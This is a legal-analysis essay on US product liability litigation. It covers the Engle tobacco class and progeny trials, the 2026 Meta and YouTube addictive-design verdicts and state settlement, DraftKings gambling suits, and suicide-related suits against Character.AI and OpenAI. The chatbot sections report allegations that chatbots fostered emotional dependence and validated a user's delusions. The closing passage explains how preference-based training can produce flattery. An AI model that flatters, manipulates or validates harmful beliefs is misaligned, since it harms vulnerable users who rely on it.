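A doctor named Howard Engle and five other people sued the major US cigarette makers in 1994. The trial judge let them represent smokers across the country, but in January 1996 an appeals court limited the class to Florida. That left an estimated 700,000 people and meant that only one state's law applied, which avoided one of the problems that ended the Castano class a few months later. The class consisted of Floridians with illnesses "caused by their addiction to cigarettes that contain nicotine", and their survivors.

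According to the Florida Supreme Court's *Engle v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (2006), the trial judge planned three phases. In the first, a jury would decide the questions common to all the smokers: whether smoking causes disease, whether nicotine is addictive, and how the companies had behaved. In the second, the same jury would decide the claims of three representative smokers and set a single sum of punitive damages for the whole class. In the third, new juries would hear the remaining smokers' claims.

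The first phase took a year. The companies' lawyers told the jury that nobody had proved cigarettes addictive and that nicotine was a "far cry from heroin or cocaine". In July 1999 the jurors found against the companies on every question. They later awarded the three smokers $12.7 million, after subtracting the smokers' shares of the fault, and in 2000 they awarded the class $145 billion in punitive damages.

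An appeals court threw out the whole judgment in 2003. In 2006, the Florida Supreme Court unanimously struck down the $145 billion punitive award as excessive, and a majority added that the jury had considered punishment too early, before the class members had proved that the companies' conduct harmed them. The court also broke up the class because the cause of illness and the smoker's own fault varied too much from person to person. But it kept most of the first jury's findings and made them binding in any suit that a class member filed within a year.

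As a result, later juries had to accept that smoking causes certain diseases, that nicotine is addictive, and that the companies had sold defective cigarettes, had been negligent, and had agreed to hide information about the dangers. The findings that the companies had made false statements and had intentionally inflicted emotional distress were too vague for later juries to use, so the court discarded them. Sebok (2006) wrote in *The Florida Supreme Court's Big Tobacco Decision* that the ruling could not have pleased either side.

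### The due-process objection

The companies argued that the remaining findings were also too vague, and that using them violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before a court takes someone's property. The Eleventh Circuit's *Graham v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company* (2017) describes the many possible defects the class jury heard about, including ammonia, ventilation holes that smokers covered with their lips, and glass fibres in filters that were still being tested. Some of these applied only to certain brands. On the verdict form, the jurors answered only yes or no to whether each company had sold defective cigarettes, so nobody knows which defects they had in mind. A smoker could therefore benefit from a finding about a feature her brand never had. The companies had asked for a more detailed form, but the trial judge refused.

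The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, partly accepted this argument at first. In 2010 it held that a smoker could rely on a finding only if the trial record showed with reasonable certainty that the class jury had decided that specific point. State appeals courts disagreed, and the companies took the question to the Florida Supreme Court, where the majority ruled against them in *Philip Morris USA, Inc. v. Douglas* (2013). It reasoned that the class's main evidence applied to every brand, since all the companies' cigarettes were addictive and caused disease. The companies had also had notice of the claims and a year-long trial to answer them.

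In *Philip Morris USA, Inc. v. Douglas*, the majority of the Florida court applied res judicata instead of the narrower rule of issue preclusion. Issue preclusion lets a party use an earlier finding only if the first jury actually decided that exact point. Res judicata covers whatever the parties argued, or could have argued, about a claim, so later judges did not need to work out which defect the jurors meant. Canady (2013) dissented because he thought the finding of a defect did not mean what the majority took it to mean.

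In Graham, the full Eleventh Circuit accepted the Florida court's answer and held that federal law did not preempt the findings. In *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. Searcy*, it later allowed a plaintiff to use the findings in a case that included concealment claims. The US Supreme Court had declined in 2007 to review the original Engle ruling, although the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had urged it to in *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co., et al. v. Engle, et al* (2007).

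The answer is fairly convincing on addiction and disease, because every brand caused both. But it makes an ordinary cigarette defective just for being addictive and harmful, a position the American Law Institute had declined to accept for "good tobacco" in 1965. The objection is stronger for concealment, because what a company hid may have changed from one decade to the next, and the class jury specified no dates or statements.

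### What each smoker still has to prove

Under Douglas, a smoker who sues for negligence or a defective product must prove that she belongs to the class, that addiction to the defendants' cigarettes was a legal cause of her illness, and how much she has lost. If she also sues over concealment, she must prove that the concealment contributed to her illness.

Most of the argument is about addiction. In earlier cases, plaintiffs raised addiction to weaken the freedom-of-choice defence. In Florida they have to prove it, because the class included only people whose addiction had made them ill. A smoker who kept smoking because she enjoyed it, and could have stopped, cannot use the class findings, however badly the companies behaved. A presentation for anti-smoking campaigners at the National Conference on Tobacco or Health warned that the companies were using this requirement to argue personal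 responsibility again. The campaigners called the argument misleading, but the companies were entitled to contest addiction because the plaintiffs' own class definition required proof of it.

Cigarette makers can use the defence again when the jury divides the fault, because even an addicted smoker might have tried harder to quit. In June 2026 a jury heard the case of Dale Stevens, who had cancer of the larynx and later died of lung cancer. RJ Reynolds argued that she knew the risks and did not do enough to quit in time, according to CVN's *Johns, et al. v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co* (2026), a record by a company that films trials. The jury awarded her family $220,000 but found her 85% at fault.

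In New Jersey, a share that high would have left the family with nothing, as it did on Rose Cipollone's failure-to-warn claim. But courts in the Engle cases have applied pure comparative fault. If the judge applies it to the Stevens verdict, the family will receive:

$220,000 × (100% − 85%) = $33,000

### How the trials have gone

Smokers have won more Engle cases than they have lost. Altria's *2025 Annual Report* counts 147 Engle verdicts involving Philip Morris by January 2026, 88 for plaintiffs and 59 for the company, which is a 60% win rate for plaintiffs before appeals. In other tobacco cases against Philip Morris since 1999, plaintiffs won 34 of 87, or 39%. The binding findings probably explain part of the difference, but the other cases took place in many states and included different kinds of claims.

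RJ Reynolds did somewhat worse over a shorter period. McGuireWoods' *Where Liability Found, Punitive Damages Not A Foregone Conclusion* (2017) found that juries assigned it some of the fault in 29 of 40 trials between the start of 2016 and August 2017. In 20 of those 29, they also decided it should pay punitive damages.

The total cost to Philip Morris has been modest for a company of its size. By the end of 2025, it had paid about $453 million on Engle judgments, including related costs and fees, plus $62 million in interest. The $453 million is about 0.3% of the punitive damages the class jury awarded against the industry.

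Juries have disagreed about how much to blame the smoker. The companies lost seven of the first nine trials, and Insurance Journal (2009) reported that jurors found the smoker 50% at fault in two cases and 57% in another. In February 2026 a jury put 40% of the fault on Timothy Walsh and 60% on RJ Reynolds, according to CVN's *Walsh v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co* (2026). The jury awarded $500,000 in compensation and $725,000 in punitive damages.

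At the low end of smokers' share of fault, Neural IT's *R.J. Reynolds & Philips Morris Hit With $25M Tobacco Verdict* describes a woman whom jurors found only 10% responsible for her fatal lung cancer, with RJ Reynolds and Philip Morris each 45% responsible. At the high end, *R.J. Reynolds wins jury verdict in Gordon "Engle progeny" trial* (2015), from RJ Reynolds's lawyers at Jones Day, reports a case in which the plaintiff's lawyer asked for $5 million in compensation. The jury awarded $5,000 and found the smoker 98% at fault, which reduced the award to $100.

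These are individual reports, several of them from lawyers or trade publications, so they show the range but not the average. Florida's percentages may be more informative than those from other states in one respect. Best and Donohue think juries elsewhere keep a smoker's share of fault below 50% to protect her damages. Jurors in the Engle cases had no need to do this, although they could still offset a high percentage by awarding more money.

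### Schoeff and the value of proving concealment

James Schoeff died of lung cancer, and his widow Joan sued RJ Reynolds. The jurors found him 25% at fault. They also found that his reliance on company statements that concealed important information was a cause of his death. They awarded $10.5 million in compensation. They also awarded $30 million in punitive damages, although his widow's lawyer had urged them not to exceed $25 million.

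The compensation then changed twice, as the Florida Supreme Court's *Schoeff v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company* (2017) recounts:

| Stage | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury's verdict | $10.5 million | $30 million | $40.5 million |
| Trial judge deducts 25% for Schoeff's fault | $7.875 million | $30 million | $37.875 million |
| Appeals court, 2015 | $7.875 million | Excessive; to be reduced or retried | Not settled |
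| Florida Supreme Court, 2017 | $10.5 million | $30 million | $40.5 million |

Florida's fault statute covers negligence and product liability but exempts "any action based upon an intentional tort", meaning a deliberate wrong such as fraud. Schoeff's family had won on both exempt and non-exempt claims for a single death. A court can't award damages twice for the same loss, so it couldn't reduce the damages for negligence without also reducing those for fraud. The majority therefore ruled out any reduction when a jury finds for the smoker on an intentional tort. It also cited the traditional rule that a victim's carelessness is no defence to deliberate harm.

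Justice Alan Lawson dissented on this point, arguing that an "action" is a whole lawsuit and that a suit over an illness caused by a product is in substance a product liability case. He also thought it made no sense to ask jurors to divide the fault and then ignore their answer. The plaintiff had conceded that her husband was partly to blame, and jurors may have set the $10.5 million award expecting the judge to reduce it. This is a good criticism of how the trials work, even if the majority read the statute correctly. A court could avoid the problem by telling jurors in advance when their percentages will count.

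The ruling makes evidence of concealment very valuable to plaintiffs. Jurors in the Schoeff trial could consider punitive damages only if they found concealment or a conspiracy to conceal. With those findings, Schoeff's widow was entitled to $40.5 million instead of $7.875 million.

Whether jurors find fraud also affects the payout in smaller cases. A jury found Wanette Smith 45% responsible for her death and awarded her widower $600,000 in compensation. The Eleventh Circuit refused to reduce the award because the jury had also found against RJ Reynolds on fraudulent concealment, according to FindLaw. A 45% reduction would have left him $330,000. In another case, jurors rejected the fraud and conspiracy claims, and the $1.6 million verdict was expected to fall to about $262,055, according to CVN's *RJR Cleared, PM Assigned a Fraction of Fault for Smoker's Cancer*.

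The class findings already establish that the companies hid information, so the two sides dispute whether this made a difference to the particular smoker. Her lawyers can argue that she would have quit sooner if she had known what the companies knew. The defence can answer that she ignored the warnings she did have. If the jury accepts her account, it may still assign her a large share of the fault, but she keeps the full compensation.

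### Large awards and what became of them

In November 2009 a Fort Lauderdale jury ordered Philip Morris to pay Lucinda Naugle about $300 million, made up of $56.6 million in compensation and $244 million in punitive damages. Naugle, an office manager, had started smoking in 1968 at 20, quit at 45, and had severe emphysema. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $36.8 million. The company appealed, and a higher court upheld its liability but ordered a new jury to decide how much it should pay.

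Other very large awards have shrunk too. In 2014 a jury awarded a smoker's widow more than $23 billion in punitive damages against RJ Reynolds, but the award fell to just under $17 million the next year, according to Nolo. In 2010 a judge reduced both the compensation and the punitive damages in another case by the smoker's 49% share of the fault, which cut the award from about $90 million to $46.3 million, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Another Punitive Damages Award in Florida Tobacco Litigation* (2010).

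RJ Reynolds argued in Schoeff that judges should consider its total exposure when they review a punitive award. If 1,200 cases each ended in a $30 million award, the company would owe $36 billion, about its share of the $145 billion award the court had already found excessive. The justices accepted that such a total might be too much, but the company had not shown that it faced 1,200 cases, and $30 million was among the highest punitive awards in the Engle trials.

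Retrials can also reduce what a smoker gets. Dawn Schlefstein, who developed severe lung disease at 49, sued RJ Reynolds in 2007, and a jury awarded her about $42 million. The case later went to a second trial, according to the company's lawyers at King & Spalding. In January 2026 the new jury awarded $675,000, about 5% of the $14 million she had asked for (Tobacco Reporter, *RJR Loses Fla. Engle Case, Damages 5% of Sought Sum*, 2026). About 44 Engle cases against Philip Morris or its parent company were still pending that April (Altria, 2026).

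## The 2026 social media cases against Meta and YouTube

On 24 and 25 March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over its treatment of young users. The Los Angeles jury also found against Google's YouTube. The plaintiffs' lawyers had borrowed heavily from the tobacco cases, using internal documents, claims about addictive design, bellwether trials and suits by state attorneys general. One of New Mexico's law firms, Motley Rice, is named after two lawyers who had represented states against the cigarette makers. In August, Meta agreed to pay most of the other states at least $12.1 billion.

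### Suing over design

Social media companies have a defence that cigarette makers never had. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, protects online services from liability for content supplied by others. A court may not treat the service as the "publisher or speaker" of what its users post. If a girl develops an eating disorder after watching other users' dieting videos, she generally can't sue the platform for failing to remove them.

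Lawyers therefore sued over features the companies had built themselves, such as endless feeds, notifications, and autoplay, which starts the next video without a tap. They argued that a company has a duty to design a reasonably safe product, no matter who writes the posts. Some courts had already accepted this argument. In 2021 a federal appeals court let a suit go ahead against Snapchat over a filter that displayed how fast a user was travelling. In 2025 Nevada's supreme court allowed a claim that TikTok had designed its app to keep young people on it for as long as possible. New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) relied on both decisions.

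But design is hard to separate from content. An endless feed of dull posts would not hold people's attention, and a recommendation algorithm chooses which posts to show. In 2024 another appeals court held that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's algorithm because its recommendations were the company's own "expressive activity". That reasoning helps plaintiffs get past Section 230, but it also gives the company a free-speech argument, since the First Amendment protects expression.

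### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, appears in court papers as K.G.M. She testified that she began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, according to The Washington Times (2026). She said that she became addicted and that this worsened her mental health problems. Thousands of similar suits were pending when hers went to trial. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled with her before the trial for undisclosed sums.

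Jurors answered the same seven questions about each company, listed for Meta in Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026). They found that both companies had negligently designed or operated their platforms and should have warned of a danger that users would not recognise. They also found that the negligence and the lack of a warning were each a substantial factor in Kaley's harm, though not necessarily the only cause. Ten jurors sided with her on every question and two with the companies. California requires nine of twelve jurors to agree in a civil case.

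The jury set her compensation at $3 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It also found "malice, oppression, or fraud", which allowed punitive damages. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports punitive damages of $2.1 million for Meta and $900,000 for YouTube, which doubled what each company owed.

Rose Cipollone's jury had assigned her 80% of the responsibility. Kaley's jury could not assign her any, because the *Verdict Form* on damages had lines only for Meta and YouTube, and their shares had to add up to 100%. The verdict therefore does not show how jurors would have divided the blame among the companies, Kaley and her parents.

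In June Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She held that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices and noted that jurors were repeatedly told not to consider content (The American Bazaar, 2026). She also rejected the free-speech defence. *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform* (Huamani, 2026) reports that both companies filed notices of appeal in July and that Google maintains YouTube is a streaming service.

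The appeals matter far more to the companies than the $6 million does. If a thousand other plaintiffs each won as much from Meta as Kaley did, Meta would owe them $4.2 billion.

### New Mexico's two trials

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 for public nuisance and under its consumer protection law, the Unfair Practices Act. Like the states that sued over Medicaid costs, it did not have to explain why any particular person had used the product. Instead, the jury estimated how many people under 18 had used Meta's platforms because the company had not properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if it had. The jury settled on 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty for each:

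75,000 × $5,000 = $375 million

For comparison, about 195,000 New Mexico users aged 13 to 17 were active on Instagram in March 2024.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the nuisance claim without a jury. Meta compared itself to a polluting factory, arguing that a court could order the owner to stop the pollution and clean it up, but not to close the factory or treat illnesses the pollution had not caused. The judge agreed. He treated the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its products, and psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children as its pollution.

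On 6 August the judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year programme, but the judge allowed five years because a longer one would treat harms that do not exist yet. He also reduced the amount because other social media companies shared the responsibility. Meta's total is $942 million, compared with a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

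Meta must also stop recommending children's accounts to adults who have no connection to them, and must prevent its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with minors. But the judge refused to order changes to infinite scroll or autoplay. He thought such changes could damage Meta unreasonably while its rivals kept the same features. The changes might also violate the First Amendment and Section 230, because these features affect how content appears.

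This is hard to reconcile with his ruling that Section 230 did not bar the state's claim about the same features. As Justice Stevens noted in Cipollone, damages can work like a regulation. If Section 230 prevents a court from ordering Meta to remove infinite scroll, Meta can argue that it also prevents a court from making Meta pay for the feature's effects. The state could answer that a payment leaves Meta free to decide how to reduce the harm. Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS.

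### What Meta's documents contained

Several of Meta's internal documents from the New Mexico trials concern how it kept teenagers on its platforms and what it knew about the effects:

- Witnesses described a report showing that by 2018 Meta knew features such as autoplay and endless scroll were "addictive-like".
- A June 2019 document on inappropriate contact with children reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers.
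- A May 2020 presentation called "Teen Fundamentals" explained that the part of the brain responsible for judgment is still immature in teenagers, which makes them "very vulnerable" to novelty and reward. It also described likes, comments and notifications as ways to keep teenagers coming back.
- An August 2022 presentation reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviours associated with problematic use. It found that 7.4% used the app late at night, when most people are asleep.

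Like the tobacco papers, these documents let a jury compare what the company knew with what it told customers. But they are weaker evidence about disease, because Meta's researchers mostly measured how teenagers used the apps, and "problematic use" is not a medical diagnosis.

Meta also created much of this evidence by studying its own products, so the verdicts could discourage the kind of safety research that Imwinkelried and McCall wanted to protect. Meta could have reduced its legal risk by publishing more of what it found. It publishes reports on how often users break its rules, but the New Mexico judge found that they were hard to locate and did not tell teenagers enough about the risks.

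### The settlement with the states

On 18 August four states, led by California, began a federal trial against Meta in Oakland. They accused it of misleading the public about the risks, using features that cause compulsive use, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. They wanted changes to the platforms and roughly $200 billion in penalties.

On 26 August, in the second week of the trial, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026), from the Georgia Attorney General's Office, calls it the largest state consumer protection settlement apart from the tobacco deals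 of the 1990s.

Some of the terms depend on whether Meta's rivals accept similar ones:

| Term | Now | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for users under 18 | 2 hours across both apps | 1 hour |
| Night-time block for users under 18 | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |
| Meta's payment over ten years | At least $12.1 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) gives a total of about $18 billion, probably because that figure includes a separate agreement with Texas. Meta says YouTube and TikTok must adopt a one-hour limit, a night-time block and age checks, and must each make a matching payment of about $5.3 billion. Half of Meta's conditional money depends on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's.

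Parents can lift the time limit and the night-time block, and neither applies to direct messages. Meta must also mute most notifications during school hours, hide like counts from teenagers by default and offer them a non-personalised feed. Teenagers can turn autoplay off, but infinite scroll stays. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data, but the public will probably not see the results (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Individuals and school districts can still sue.

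New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the settlement is weaker than what his state won, partly because it does not ban romantic chatbot conversations with minors. The settlement is stricter on screen time than Judge Biedscheid's limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day.

### Who bears the cost

The cigarette makers' payments under the Master Settlement Agreement depend on their sales, and they passed most of the cost on to smokers through higher prices. Meta can't do this, because Facebook and Instagram are free and it earns its money by selling advertising. It could try to charge advertisers more, but its guaranteed payment is a fixed sum that doesn't depend on how much time teenagers spend on Instagram. The advertising price that earned Meta the most before the settlement should therefore still earn it the most afterwards, so its shareholders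 will probably bear most of the cost.

This is fairer to customers than the tobacco settlement, but it removes the price rise, which did the most for public health by discouraging heavy use. Any benefit must come from the time limits and other changes, or from what the states do with the money. The payments are also small for Meta. The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, estimates that $17 billion over ten years amounts to roughly ten days' profit a year.

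The states' tobacco income falls when people quit smoking, but their guaranteed income from Meta does not fall if teenagers leave Instagram. The states also have a financial reason to press YouTube and TikTok to join, since that would bring in about $5 billion more from Meta and $10.6 billion from the other two companies.

### Does social media cause mental illness?

Meta's strongest defence is that the science is unsettled. In New Mexico, three of its experts testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. A report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, listed other proposed explanations for the decline in teenagers' mental health, including gun violence, poverty and isolation.

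The state's experts disagreed. Jean Twenge testified that most studies that follow adolescents over time support a causal link, as do experiments in which people give up or cut down on social media. Zachary Ward estimated that 21% of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. He adjusted for other factors recorded in a 2023 state survey and drew on published research. But it is hard to tell from a survey taken at one time whether social media made teenagers depressed or depressed teenagers spent more time on it.

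The judge accepted the state's view and found that the analysis by Meta's three experts was too restrictive. He also noted that none of them regularly treats patients. This is a poor reason to discount them, because doctors mostly see teenagers who are already ill, which makes it hard to judge causes across a population.

After the cigarette makers' decades of denial, jurors may distrust any company that calls the science unsettled. However, the evidence linking smoking to lung cancer was much stronger than today's evidence linking Instagram to depression. The judge also found that social media has benefits, such as helping isolated people find others like them and small businesses reach customers.

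### Parents, free speech and rivals

The freedom-of-choice defence is weak against someone who started using YouTube at 6. A company can more plausibly hold the parents responsible, since they decide whether a young child has a phone and can set rules for it. The settlement also gives parents responsibility by letting them lift the main limits. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement relies too much on parents and too little on safer design. Parents can reasonably be expected to use controls that work, but they could not have known what Meta's own research had found.

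In *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, Clay Calvert (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, notes another objection, that some of the changes would violate the First Amendment if a law required them. A legislature that limited teenagers to two hours a day would have to defend the limit in court. The attorneys general did not have to, because Meta agreed to the limit while facing a $200 billion claim. But companies often give up rights to settle a case, as the cigarette makers did when they accepted limits on their advertising in 1998.

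Critics also call the deal "regulatory capture via litigation", meaning that Meta is using the states to impose its own terms on competitors. YouTube and TikTok were not parties to the case, but Calvert thinks they may now have to choose between paying about $5.3 billion each and risking a lawsuit. Calvert wrote in September that Google and TikTok might not join the deal. Meta does have a legitimate reason to want them included, because many teenagers may switch apps if only Meta limits their time. A 2024 Pew Research Center survey found that 73% of US teenagers used YouTube daily, 57% used TikTok daily and 50% used Instagram daily.

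### Compulsive use as a legal injury

Whether people can be addicted to an app in the way they can be addicted to nicotine is disputed, but the Los Angeles jurors did not have to decide. They were asked about negligence, warnings and harm, and none of the questions mentioned addiction. The New Mexico judge also avoided the issue, writing that the evidence against the design features was the same whether one called the result "addiction" or "problematic use". Florida smokers in the Engle cases, by contrast, must prove they were addicted.

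Plaintiffs have had less success against online betting companies. In De Leon v. DraftKings, gamblers alleged that the company's "VIP Hosts" had encouraged them to keep betting, including one who received another promotion after telling his host that he was behind on his bills. Denise Cote, a federal judge in New York, dismissed the case in December 2025. The law firm Kilpatrick's *Southern District of New York rejects addiction and consumer fraud claims* quotes her reasoning that the plaintiffs' mental illness was "real and severe" but that product liability law did not cover it without physical injury or property damage. New York allows only narrow exceptions to that requirement. She also thought the plaintiffs were trying to get around the state legislature's decision to legalise online betting.

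The judge also rejected the deception claims, because the app disclosed the terms of its promotions and a reasonable customer would have read them. The hosts' messages did not count as consumer deception because they were personal offers rather than public statements. Tushnet (2025), in *reasonable consumers read promotion terms on a gambling app, court rules*, criticises both points and says the second could help companies avoid liability for any messages their AI systems send to customers.

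Rulings in other courts have been mixed. A federal judge in Pennsylvania ruled in March 2026 that DraftKings owed compulsive gamblers no duty of care, according to the Times Observer (2026). A judge in Illinois had earlier held that a betting app's interface could count as a product, according to Bloomberg Law's *DraftKings, FanDuel Cases Push Bounds of Design Defect Case Law*.

These plaintiffs' cases differed from Kaley's partly because they were adults taking part in an activity their state had chosen to allow. The gamblers in New York and Pennsylvania also lost before they could search the company's files for the kind of evidence that helped the plaintiffs against Meta, because judges usually rule on a motion to dismiss before most discovery.

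## The chatbot suits against Character.AI and OpenAI

The gamblers who sued DraftKings in New York lost before they could search the company's files. Megan Garcia got further with her suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. Dozens of private plaintiffs and nine states have since sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

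By December 2026 no jury had decided any of these cases:

| Case | Filed | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | October 2024 | Settled in January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | August 2025 | Pending, as one of the coordinated California cases |
| Coordinated California cases against OpenAI | From August 2025 | 33 suits pending before one judge |
| Florida v. OpenAI | June 2026 | Pending |
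| Eight other states v. OpenAI | October 2026 | Pending in eight separate state courts |

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app for chatting with fictional characters. Two former Google engineers founded the company behind it, Character Technologies. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, began using the app in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters based on the television series Game of Thrones. Some of the conversations were romantic or sexual.

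The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) summarises Garcia's allegations. Her son was addicted within a couple of months, quit his basketball team and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media for his problems. He died by suicide in February 2024.

The judge, Anne Conway, had to assume that these allegations were true, because the companies had asked her to dismiss the case before anyone tested the evidence. They argued mainly that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output and that product liability did not apply because the app was a service.

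Conway accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, but she thought it had not explained why words assembled by a language model are speech. She drew on a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human has made the expressive choice that the First Amendment protects if a platform lets an AI system decide which posts are hateful. Conway was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech at that stage, so the companies could argue the point again later.

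Courts do not usually treat words and ideas as products, and they have rejected product liability claims over violent video games and Dungeons & Dragons books. Conway therefore allowed the product liability claims only for alleged defects in the app. The defects Garcia alleged included the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to block indecent content. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects.

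That reasoning needs more support for some of the defects than for others. The app was rated for ages 12 and over at the time, so an age check would have kept out a 14-year-old only if the company had also raised the minimum age.

Conway also let Garcia pursue Google, which had supplied computing services tailored to Character.AI's needs. She dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Futurism.

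George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) recounts that a POLITICO journalist called the ruling AI's "Big Tobacco Moment". The comparison was premature, because the ruling did not establish what the companies had done, and the case did not establish it later. A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google. ABC17 News reported that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not available.

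For decades, cigarette makers refused to settle with smokers, whereas Character.AI settled with Garcia after 15 months. It had already stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended chats, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Settling spared the companies a trial over a child's death, but it meant that no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, which other judges are free to disagree with.

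### Raine v. OpenAI and the misuse defence

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Raine and Raine's *Complaint* (2025) makes the design defect and failure-to-warn claims twice, once under strict liability and once under negligence. The family can still rely on the negligence claims if the courts decide that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, because a company can be negligent in providing a service.

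The Raines allege that OpenAI knew that "capturing users' emotional reliance meant market dominance", and that it released GPT-4o despite knowing the danger to minors. The law firm Tyson & Mendes finds it more startling that OpenAI allegedly had the technical ability to detect such a crisis and intervene but did not use it. If the family can prove this, their design claim would be much stronger, because a safeguard the company already had is an obvious candidate for a safer design.

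OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his death (Kang 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). Its terms "prohibit the use of ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm" (quoted in PC Gamer, *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*). The company also said that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

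The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act", Gizmodo reported.

OpenAI holds the user responsible when it argues misuse, as cigarette makers did with the freedom-of-choice defence. But smokers used cigarettes as the makers intended, while OpenAI argues that Adam used ChatGPT in a way the company had forbidden.

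I find the argument from the terms of use weak. Under product liability law, a maker is generally expected to plan for misuse it can foresee, and OpenAI foresaw this misuse, since it trained ChatGPT to direct suicidal users to crisis lines. The terms are also a poor substitute for a warning, because they list what users may not do but not how the product might fail. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that some safeguards might not work in longer conversations (Los Angeles Times, 2025), information a parent could have used earlier.

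OpenAI's argument about cause is much stronger. If ChatGPT did urge Adam to get help more than 100 times, jurors could reasonably doubt that one more safeguard would have saved him. The family can answer that the chatbot detected the danger and should have ended the conversations. California uses pure comparative fault, so a jury that blamed both sides could still award damages.

### The coordinated California cases

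Plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California in November 2025, and their lawyers asked the courts to put the suits under one judge. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) granted the request for twelve suits on 3 February. Each plaintiff keeps a separate case, but one judge manages the evidence and legal arguments the cases share.

OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. OpenAI had already asked for a pause, and the order halted every case until a new judge took over. The Raines had sued first and probably had the most to lose from a delay. But coordination also helps plaintiffs who could not afford to investigate OpenAI alone.

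In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee to lead the plaintiffs' side. By then Microsoft was also a defendant, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

There were 33 coordinated suits by December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Conway's ruling does not bind a California judge. In 2023 a California court described Facebook as more like a service, but it did not consider whether features such as recommendation algorithms might be products.

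One of the newer plaintiffs is Charbel Habib of Lebanon, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026. Mathias had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and his family thought it was safe. "If my son knew that there was a risk, he wouldn't have touched it," his father said. A failure-to-warn claim requires proof that the user would have avoided the product if he had known the risk. That is easier to believe of a schoolboy in 2023 than of a smoker in the 1980s, who had seen a warning on every pack.

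Another case concerns someone who was not a user. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose". His estate has brought a separate suit, alleging that the chatbot validated his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI has so far failed to stop that suit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI cannot argue that Adams chose the risk, but it can argue that her son was responsible for killing her. A jury may find that easier to accept in his estate's case than in hers.

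### How training can produce flattery and attachment

The plaintiffs in California say several design choices foster dependence: flattery, human-like empathy, memory for intimate details, prompts to keep talking, and constant availability.

Flattery can be a side effect of ordinary training. A chatbot first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. People then pick the reply they prefer from each of many pairs, and a second model learns to score replies as those people would. Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot so its replies get higher scores.

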